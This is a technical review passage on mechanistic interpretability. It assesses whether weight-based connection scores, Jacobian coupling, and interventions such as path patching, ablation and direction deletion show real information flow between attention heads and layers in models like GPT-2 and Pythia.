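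Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. Within each type of weight, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Harmful weights were common only at moderate effectiveness, where they mixed with helpful ones. High effectiveness is therefore a good sign that a weight is helpful, but connection scores don't measure effectiveness. The composition score adds up the squares of all the virtual weights between two components, including any that are interference. Weighting directions by how much they vary in the data removes directions the model never uses, but a writer and a reader can use the same direction on different kinds of text without interacting.

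It is unknown how much interference contributes to the maps of GPT-2 small or Llama-3.1-8B. The Transformer Circuits Thread study used a model with only one layer, so it had no links from one head to a later one. The model was also trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training ended. More training could raise or lower the proportion of harmful weights, since it would remove some errors but also pack more features into the same space.

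### Alignment in networks that never generalised

Even when a strong connection carries information, it may reveal little about what the model has learned. One example comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 97 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 97). Some runs grokked, but seven memorised the training examples perfectly and answered at most 13% of new ones correctly.

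They then compared the directions that attention writes with the directions that the MLP reads. For each matrix they took the 11 strongest directions, computed the principal angles between the two subspaces and averaged the cosines:

| Runs | Weight decay | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 14 that grokked | 1.0 | 0.923 |
| 1 that did not | 1.0 | 0.947 |
| 3 that did not | 0.3 | 0.918 |
| 3 that did not | 0.1 | 0.839 |
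| Random subspaces | – | 0.248 |

An average of 0.923 corresponds to a projection kernel of at least 9.4 out of 11, compared with a chance level of about 0.9. In both kinds of run, the MLP reads from almost exactly the same subspace that attention writes to. The highest value comes from a run that never grokked, but that is only one network.

All of these networks probably use the connection. The model gives its answer at the position of the equals sign, and only attention can bring the two numbers there, so an MLP that helps to produce the answer has to read what attention wrote. This is true whether the network can add or has only memorised a table of answers, so a map of the weights would show the same bright cell in both cases.

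A measure based on the networks' outputs did separate the two groups. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions of the MLP's output matrix were needed to keep the outputs on test examples within 10% of their original values. The networks that grokked needed about 9, and the others needed 48 to 69. This count changed while the networks were learning to generalise. These networks are very small and have one simple task, but they are enough to show that strong alignment between two components does not imply a general solution.

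### Layer maps from actual prompts

A third kind of map reflects both weights and activity, because it is based on how a layer responds to small changes in a particular input. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, ran more than 30 language models on prompts and computed a Jacobian for each layer, a matrix that describes how the layer's addition to the stream would change if its input changed slightly. The Jacobian depends on the weights, which neurons are active and where the heads attend, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

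For two layers with Jacobians $J_1$ and $J_2$, they take the $K$ strongest input directions $V_2$ and output directions $U_2$ of the second layer and check whether the first layer uses the same ones. The coupling score is

$$c_K = 1 - \frac{\|U_2^\top J_1 V_2 - S_1\|_F}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the $K$ largest singular values of $J_1$ and $S_1$ is the diagonal matrix that contains them. If the layers have the same directions in the same order, the product equals $S_1$ and the score is 1.

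Coupling in this sense is a form of similarity. The formula compares the layers' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other, so two layers can score 1 even if neither reads what the other writes. Aubry and colleagues also describe a variant that swaps the two sets of directions, which comes closer to measuring a connection.

Their theoretical argument covers a special case in which similarity and connection coincide. If every layer's Jacobian has the form $USU^\top$, each layer reads and writes along the same directions and amplifies them in the same way. The part of the stream along direction $j$ then grows by a factor of $1 + s_j$ per layer, so it grows exponentially with depth. The length of the stream grew roughly exponentially in most of the trained models, which is consistent with this special case but doesn't establish that it holds.

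Layers were clearly coupled in trained models but not in untrained ones. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, the coupling increased throughout training. Aubry and colleagues drew the layers of Pythia-12B as networks, with thicker lines for stronger coupling, and links between neighbouring layers became increasingly dominant. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* reports that the Pythia family keeps the alignment between neighbouring layers in its weights. Measuring coupling during the training of OLMo-2 or TinyLlama, which lose that alignment, would show whether coupling and alignment change together.

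Across models, the average coupling between layers correlated with benchmark scores and accounted for about 80% of their variation ($R^2 = 0.8$). The correlation was stronger than for the number of parameters, the number of layers or the width of the stream. The scores came from six standard tests, including grade-school mathematics and multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

This figure calls for caution because the score can be well above zero even when layers are unrelated. The product in the formula is then close to zero, and the score depends only on the singular values of the first layer. With ten equal singular values it would be $1 - \sqrt{10}/10 \approx 0.68$, and with one singular value much larger than the rest it would be close to 0. Some models could therefore score higher partly because their layers spread their response over more directions, whether or not those directions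 match. Subtracting the score expected from randomly rotated directions would remove this effect.

Better training may also raise both coupling and benchmark scores without one causing the other. The same problem affects a second test, on small image models, where coupling accounted for 93% of the variation in accuracy. The data points in that test are successive stages of three training runs, and almost anything that grows during training would correlate with accuracy.

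A Jacobian brings the map closer to what the model does on a given prompt, but it describes the effect of a small hypothetical change. A layer may be highly sensitive to a direction that no earlier component has written to. Researchers have to change a component's actual output to find out whether it affects another component.

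## Testing claims of information flow by intervention

Suppose a heat map has a bright cell for an earlier component A and a later component B. To conclude that A informs B, and that this affects what the model does, one needs five premises:

1. A's output directions overlap with B's input directions by more than chance.
2. A writes something in the shared directions on real text.
3. The signal survives until B reads it.
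4. B's output depends on the signal.
5. The model's behaviour depends on B's output.

The weights alone can show only that one component's output overlaps with what another reads. A direct link requires some overlap, because a component picks up nothing from an output perpendicular to everything it reads. But trained models also contain overlaps that serve no purpose, such as interference weights. *B04 — Weight Alignment*, part of an online framework for checking claims about circuits, warns that two heads' aligned directions may never be active together on the text in question.

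Researchers can check fairly easily whether A writes in the shared directions by running the model on suitable text, projecting A's output onto those directions and measuring how much the projection varies. The remaining premises are harder to check.

### Writes that later components erase

A later component can erase an earlier component's output from the residual stream by adding the negative of that output. In the four-layer transformer gelu-4l, the output of head 0.2 stays in the stream until the end of layer 1. Six heads in layer 2 then together remove about 90% of it by writing in the opposite direction. Removing the output of head 0.2 from the value inputs of the layer 2 heads eliminates most of this erasure, so the six heads read what they erase through V-composition.

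A head in layer 3 could therefore have a high composition score with head 0.2 and still receive almost nothing from it. The six erasing heads read 0.2's output but only remove it. The composition score has no sign, so it can't show whether a head passes a signal on or cancels it.

Writes can also lose their direction more gradually, as later layers react to them. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and measured how much of a write's original direction remained at the end of the network. A write made before the second layer kept about a tenth, while writes in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Between the first two layers and the last one, the stream mostly preserved a write's direction. Connection scores rely on signals keeping their direction, so they are least reliable for long links from the first layers. Wang's map of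 GPT-2 small shows many such links, including those from layer 0 to layers 10 and 11.

### Indirect routes and backup heads

Even if changing component A's output changes component B's, the effect may have travelled through a third component. For example, the duplicate-token head 3.0 could influence the S-inhibition head 7.9 directly or through an induction head whose output 7.9 reads. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measures links between heads by changing one head, letting the rest of the model respond, and then passing on only the resulting change in a second head. Components between the two heads can carry part of this effect, so the paper states that its score "does not establish direct communication between the two heads". Isolating the direct link requires holding the intermediate components at their original outputs.

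Backup heads create the opposite problem, since removing a component that matters can have little effect, as with the name movers of the IOI circuit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each head separately.

Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the intact model, a dormant backup head can have the same activity and gradient as an irrelevant head, and that removing either can have no effect. Their method therefore removes the main heads first, then measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows. This ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar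 damage, the figure dropped to 40%, so the growth depends on which heads are missing. The method only works if researchers already know which heads are the main ones.

### Splitting heads into single directions

*Talking Heads* introduced a way to find links in single directions of the weights and then test those directions by intervention. The researchers began with one known link of each type in GPT-2 small. The duplicate-token head 3.0 feeds the values of 7.9, the S-inhibition heads feed the queries of the name mover 9.9, and the previous-token head 4.11 feeds the keys of the induction head 5.5. Since scores for whole heads had proved unreliable, the researchers used singular value decomposition to write each head's OV or QK matrix as a sum,

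$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each term has one input direction $v_i$, one output direction $u_i$ and one gain $s_i$. They then scored each term separately.

The formula for the composition score explains why splitting helps. If $C_\ell$ is the score between a writer's term $\ell$ and the whole reader, then

$$C^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, C_\ell^2,$$

where $q_\ell$ is the term's share of the writer's squared gain. The squared score for a whole head is thus an average over its terms, and one strong term can disappear in it. Suppose a writer and a reader each use 64 directions equally. One of the writer's terms has a $C_\ell^2$ of ten times chance, and the other 63 are at chance. Then $C^2$ is $(10+63)/64 \approx 1.14$ times chance, and $C$ rises only from 0.036 to 0.039. The z-score is about 7, whereas Wang reports a median of 18 for the above-chance query links in GPT-2 small. On a map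 of whole heads, this link would look unremarkable.

In head 8.6, term 2 (counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above the average of the head's terms when paired with the name mover 9.9. If the 64 scores were normally distributed, the highest would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above average. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant term each, and head 3.0 had two that stood out in its link to 7.9. The researchers conclude that these heads communicate through channels of only one or two dimensions.

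The dominant term need not have the largest gain; in head 8.6, it has the third largest. *B04 — Weight Alignment* compares only the strongest output direction of one head with the strongest input direction of another, so its measure could miss the link from 8.6 to 9.9. Its description of this alignment as a necessary condition for composition is therefore too strict.

### Interventions on single directions

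To test the channels, the researchers measured an inhibition score for head 9.9, which is its attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score averaged about 0.7 in the unedited model. Setting the gain of a single dominant term to zero generally lowered the score by 7% to 14%, but had little effect in head 7.3.

A more drastic edit kept only one of the 64 terms in each S-inhibition head. The inhibition score was still about 0.3 when the edit kept the terms that best matched head 9.9, but only 0.04 when it kept those with the largest gains. The match with head 9.9 was therefore a much better guide than gain to which directions mattered.

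The researchers also replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one term's output direction. The correct name came first in half of their 200 test sentences and second in the rest. The sign of the multiple determined whether head 9.9 avoided the first name or the second, regardless of which was correct. The direction therefore carries a name's position ("first" or "second") rather than the name itself. Terms without a role in the channel did not have this effect, and neither did randomly chosen heads.

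These edits show that 9.9 depends on the directions, but some of the effect could reach it indirectly through layer 8, because removing a term from 7.9 removes it for every later component.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that changing activity along a direction can also mislead by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. For example, a network might copy its input $x$ to two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_3$, and leave a third, $h_2$, at zero. Its output, $2h_2 + h_3$, then equals $x$ and normally depends only on $h_3$. Replacing the part of the neurons' activity that lies along $(1,1,0)$ with its value for another input $x'$ adds $(x'-x)/2$ to both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output becomes $x + (x'-x) = x'$. The direction seems to carry the input, but the change affects the output only through $h_2$, which is normally inactive. One can detect this illusion by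 removing the part of the direction that the output ignores (here $h_1$) and repeating the test. In this example the effect then disappears, because $h_2$ is zero for both inputs.

Taking the direction from the writer's weights offers some protection. The first layer in the example can write only along $(1,0,1)$, so its singular directions cannot include $h_2$. But a real head has 64 output directions and may hardly use some of them on real text.

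*Talking Heads* answers the objection by copying the activity in the S-inhibition channel between sentences that differ only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the correct name and reversed its answer in 35% of cases. On the same two measures, a baseline from the work on the illusion had no useful effect (−8% and 0%), while a direction trained for the task had a larger effect than the channel (111.5% and 45.1%).

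The trained direction's larger effect does not make it a better account of the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, and training that rewards large effects favours such parts. On a movie review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with the usual objective moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend patching the whole state at the same place for comparison. The S-inhibition directions come from the weights, so training for a large effect can't have inflated their measured effects.

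In a further experiment, the researchers gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and had it name the missing one. They set one term in each of three S-inhibition heads to values based on the position of the correct answer. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%, so the channel can steer head 9.9 to items in a list. But the values can only be chosen if the answer's position is already known, so the method doesn't make the model better at finding the answer.

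A strong match in the weights can also have a weak effect. The term that scored highest for the queries of head 9.9 was in head 8.3, which seems to attend to plausible continuations. For example, it attends to "pork" more after "eating" than after "drinking". Adding a multiple of the term's output direction to the stream raised 9.9's average attention from 9% to 12% on the word that 8.3 attended to, but the effect varied between examples. Removing the term changed the inhibition score on the IOI task by less than 0.01. The link may matter more on other text, but the brightest cell doesn't necessarily mark the largest effect.

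### Why the method missed the induction circuit

The method failed for K-composition. No term stood out in the link from the previous-token head 4.11 to the induction head 5.5, although this is one of the best-established connections in GPT-2 small. Wang's score for whole heads does detect this connection.

The two links carry different amounts of information, which may explain the result. An S-inhibition head has to indicate one of two positions, which a single number can do. A previous-token head has to indicate which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions. If so, splitting heads into terms would be good at finding narrow channels and poor at finding broad ones, and scoring whole heads would do the reverse.

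Many newer models have no single QK matrix to split because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on how far apart two tokens are. For these models, *Talking Heads* suggests scoring the query and key matrices individually but doesn't test this.

### Freezing a community of heads

Wang tested a whole group of heads, the Louvain community in GPT-2 small that contains the five induction heads. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict them only in the second block, by copying from the first. Its average loss was 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, and Wang used the difference, 12.40, as the measure of copying.

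Wang froze a head by replacing its attention-weighted average of values with a constant, the mean over all positions and prompts. Freezing all 30 heads of the community removed 94.7% of the model's copying. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, and freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. The loss on the first block hardly changed, so the drop came from worse copying and not from the random tokens becoming easier to predict. Freezing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which means the correct token got about 40% less probability on average.

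Freezing the community reduces copying more than freezing random sets does, partly because the community contains five heads that were already known to copy. A fairer test is to freeze only the other 25, which removed 72.9% of the copying, compared with 2.8% for matched random sets. Freezing only the previous-token head 4.11 removed 1.9%, and freezing only the remaining 24 heads removed 13.5%. These separate effects sum to 15.4%, far less than 72.9%, so some of the 24 heads probably compensate when 4.11 is frozen.

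Wang concludes that the community contains machinery for copying that a search for individual induction heads would miss. That is plausible, but the five induction heads are just the five with the strongest induction behaviour, so some of the other 25 may be weaker ones that a longer list would have included. Freezing the 30 heads with the strongest induction behaviour would show whether the weights reveal anything that ranking heads by behaviour does not.

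Wang repeated the test in five more models. The table shows the percentage of copying lost. Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
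| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The best replication is in GPT-2 medium, where freezing the five strongest induction heads had little effect but freezing the community of 47 heads removed nearly all copying. In GPT-Neo, freezing random sets of heads did almost as much damage as freezing the community, so the result is uninformative, and Wang treats it as a caveat. In GPT-2 large, freezing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the damage was far from specific to copying.

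The community in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. There were too few other heads to match it layer by layer, so half of each layer-matched random set came from the community. Intervening on random sets of 443 heads from outside the community removed only 2.9% of copying. Most of the heads needed for copying must therefore be inside the community, but it is so large that this narrows the search for them very little.

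Wang tested only the community whose function was already known. Nobody knows what the other four communities in GPT-2 small do, or whether freezing one of them would also impair copying more than freezing a random set of heads. Freezing a whole head removes its output to every component that reads it, so the experiment shows that the community contains heads needed for copying, but not that those heads exchange information along the links on the map.

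A smaller experiment tested the links somewhat more directly. Wang ranked all neurons in GPT-2 small by their connection scores with the five induction heads and froze the top 1,000. This removed 19.5% of copying and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.11 nats. Freezing matched random neurons removed 0.1% of copying, and freezing the top 100 removed 0.6%. The scores therefore identify neurons that support copying, but the support is spread over hundreds of them.

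### Deleting two directions from the whole stream

Wang also used the weights to look for directions of the residual stream that copying depends on. Let $X$ stand for any of the heads' query, key, value and output matrices, or for an embedding or unembedding matrix, arranged so that its columns are directions in the stream. Adding all of these together, with equal weight for each, gives

$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top)}.$$

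For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top S v$ is the sum of its squared composition scores with all the matrices. The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions that the model's heads and embeddings use most. From the top ten, Wang picked the two that matched position much more strongly than token identity, since induction depends on the order of tokens. Wang then removed these two directions from the stream at the input of every layer and before the unembedding.

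Deleting them removed 82% to 96% of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. Wang compared the result with three other ways to choose two directions. Outlier coordinates are the two individual coordinates with the largest typical values. Activation PCA takes the directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text, and positional PCA takes the main directions of the position information. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of copying lost and the second is the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats:

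| Model | Wang's directions | Outlier coordinates | Activation PCA | Positional PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3 / 1.6 | 57.5 / 4.2 | 87.4 / 7.0 | 31.3 / 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5 / 3.4 | 71.2 / 5.1 | 88.5 / 7.7 | 2.3 / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8 / 1.3 | −19.0 / 1.8 | 86.6 / 3.4 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8 / 8.1 | 35.4 / 2.4 | 42.0 / 3.8 | 32.1 / 4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9 / 9.7 | 83.5 / 6.9 | 78.0 / 7.2 | 87.9 / 6.5 |
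| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5 / 8.6 | 36.5 / 8.4 | 84.5 / 8.2 | 68.1 / 9.3 |

Even the smallest increase in text loss, 1.3 nats, cuts the correct token's probability to about a quarter of its original value on average. The largest, 9.7 nats, leaves Pythia-2.8B predicting text about as badly as random guessing among its roughly 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8 nats. A model in that state can do very little, so its failure to copy isn't evidence that the two directions serve copying in particular.

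Wang's directions are more selective in the GPT-2 models, though still not selective in absolute terms. In GPT-2 small, the deletion raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.25 to 11.89 nats but hardly changed the loss on the first block. Activation PCA removed slightly more copying in GPT-2 medium and large, but it did more than twice as much damage to ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, freezing the community removed more copying than the deletion did, with less than a third of the damage to ordinary text.

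In the table, Wang's directions have no clear advantage for the larger Pythia models. In Pythia-2.8B, positional PCA removed more copying than Wang's directions and did less damage to performance on ordinary text. In Pythia-6.9B, activation PCA came close to Wang's directions on both measures.

In the Pythia models, the directions depend partly on measured activity, although Wang describes them as derived from the weights alone. These models have no matrix of position embeddings, so Wang estimated one from the stream's average activity at each position on random tokens and used it to choose the final two directions. When Wang instead took the two directions with the largest eigenvalues in Pythia-160M, the deletion removed 46% of copying, compared with 95.8% for the original choice.

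### Changing one link at a time

Deleting a head or a direction affects every component that reads it. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another. In the IOI task, it could test whether the S-inhibition head 8.10 feeds the queries of the name mover 9.9:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record every component's output.
2. Run it on a comparison sentence with different names and record the output of 8.10.
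3. Run the original sentence again, but compute the queries of 9.9 as if 8.10 had written its output from the comparison sentence. Leave all its other inputs unchanged.
4. Let the new output of 9.9 affect later components and measure the change in the model's answer.

The residual stream is a sum, so the third step just subtracts one term from 9.9's input and adds another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of a link $e_{ij}$ from component $i$ to component $j$ as

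$$s_{ij}(x) = M(f(x)) - M\!\left(f(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde h]})\right),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output on text $x$, $M$ is a measure of its behaviour, such as the preference for the correct name, and $\tilde h$ is the replacement signal. Repeating this for every link gives a causal heat map with the same rows and columns as a map of connection scores. It can also have separate versions for queries, keys and values.

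Such a map holds only for the chosen text, replacement signal and measure of behaviour. Backup components can make an important link look weak. An automated method called ACDC also requires choosing a threshold. It works backwards from the model's output, dropping each link whose effect is below the threshold and then examining what feeds the remaining components.

Testing every link separately also takes a lot of computation. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 links between heads, MLPs and the residual stream, and each needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. It multiplies the change in the writer's output by the gradient, which measures how sensitive $M$ is to small changes in the reader's input. The estimate can be far too low where the gradient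 is close to zero. For example, if a head puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change to its query has almost no effect, but replacing the whole signal might move the attention elsewhere. A variant, EAP-IG, reduces this error by using gradients from several points between the original and the replacement.

Connection scores could reduce the computation needed for patching by suggesting which links to patch first. A good test would be to patch every link between heads on several tasks and check whether links with high scores tend to have larger effects than other links of the same type and length.

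### What two layers compute only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure dependence between whole layers. Suppose layer $i$ adds $g_i(h)$ to a stream vector $h$, and layer $j$ follows it. What layer $i$ wrote changes the output of layer $j$ by

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h).$$

The difference is zero if layer $j$ writes the same output with or without layer $i$. If layer $j$ were a fixed matrix $A$, the difference would be exactly $A\,g_i(h)$, the part of layer $i$'s output that layer $j$ reads. The measure therefore closely corresponds to virtual weights, but it uses actual signals and includes the effects of attention, normalisation and non-linear neurons.

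Kim and Lim divided the length of $\delta_{ij}$ by the length of what layer $j$ actually writes. For neighbouring layers in seven models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, this ratio averaged 0.30 to 0.43 at the earliest available stage of training and 0.52 to 0.80 at the end. They also extended the measure to groups of three to six neighbouring layers by subtracting everything smaller subsets of the group can explain. These joint effects started much weaker than the pairwise effects and grew more during training.

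An intervention tested whether the joint effects matter by subtracting them from the stream just after the last layer of each group. The control subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Removing the joint effect did more damage than the control in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For pairs of layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 6.6, compared with 3.0 for the random vector. For groups of three, the factors were 809 and 2.0.

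The random vector is a weak control because the stream's activity is concentrated in a few directions, which most random vectors largely miss. A stricter control would subtract a vector of the same length that points along the layer's typical output. Still, the consistency across models is good evidence that layers depend on what earlier layers write.

The results also support the distinction between similarity and connection. Across all pairs of layers, those with more similar activations, as measured by CKA, tended to have weaker joint effects, with rank correlations between −0.66 and −0.19. A bright block on a similarity map therefore suggests, if anything, that its layers depend less on one another.

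The measure is too coarse to test individual cells on a map of heads because it treats each layer as a unit. The deletion experiments cover only neighbouring layers, so they provide no evidence about the long links on Wang's map. Skipping a layer also creates stream vectors that the model would not normally produce.

### What each result supports

Each kind of evidence supports a different statement:

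| Evidence | Concerns | What one can say |
|---|---|---|
| Connection score above chance | A pair | B's input weights can pick up some of what A writes |
| Editing one direction of A's output | A direction and a pair | On the tested text, B depends on what A writes in that direction, directly or through other components |
| Path patching with other components held fixed | A pair | On the tested text, the direct link from A to B affects the chosen behaviour |
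| Joint effect of two layers | A pair of layers | What the earlier layer writes changes what the later one writes |
| Freezing a community | A group | The behaviour needs some of the group's members |
| Deleting a direction from the whole stream | A direction | The model needs the direction, and may need it for much more than the tested behaviour |

A negative result from any of these interventions is weaker evidence, because backups can hide a real dependence.

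Only path patching supports the claim that a particular component passes information directly to another. The link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers in GPT-2 small comes closest to satisfying all five premises. Wang and colleagues traced it by path patching when they discovered the IOI circuit. *Talking Heads* found matching directions in the weights, and changing those directions redirected the name mover's attention. Most of this evidence comes from one type of sentence.
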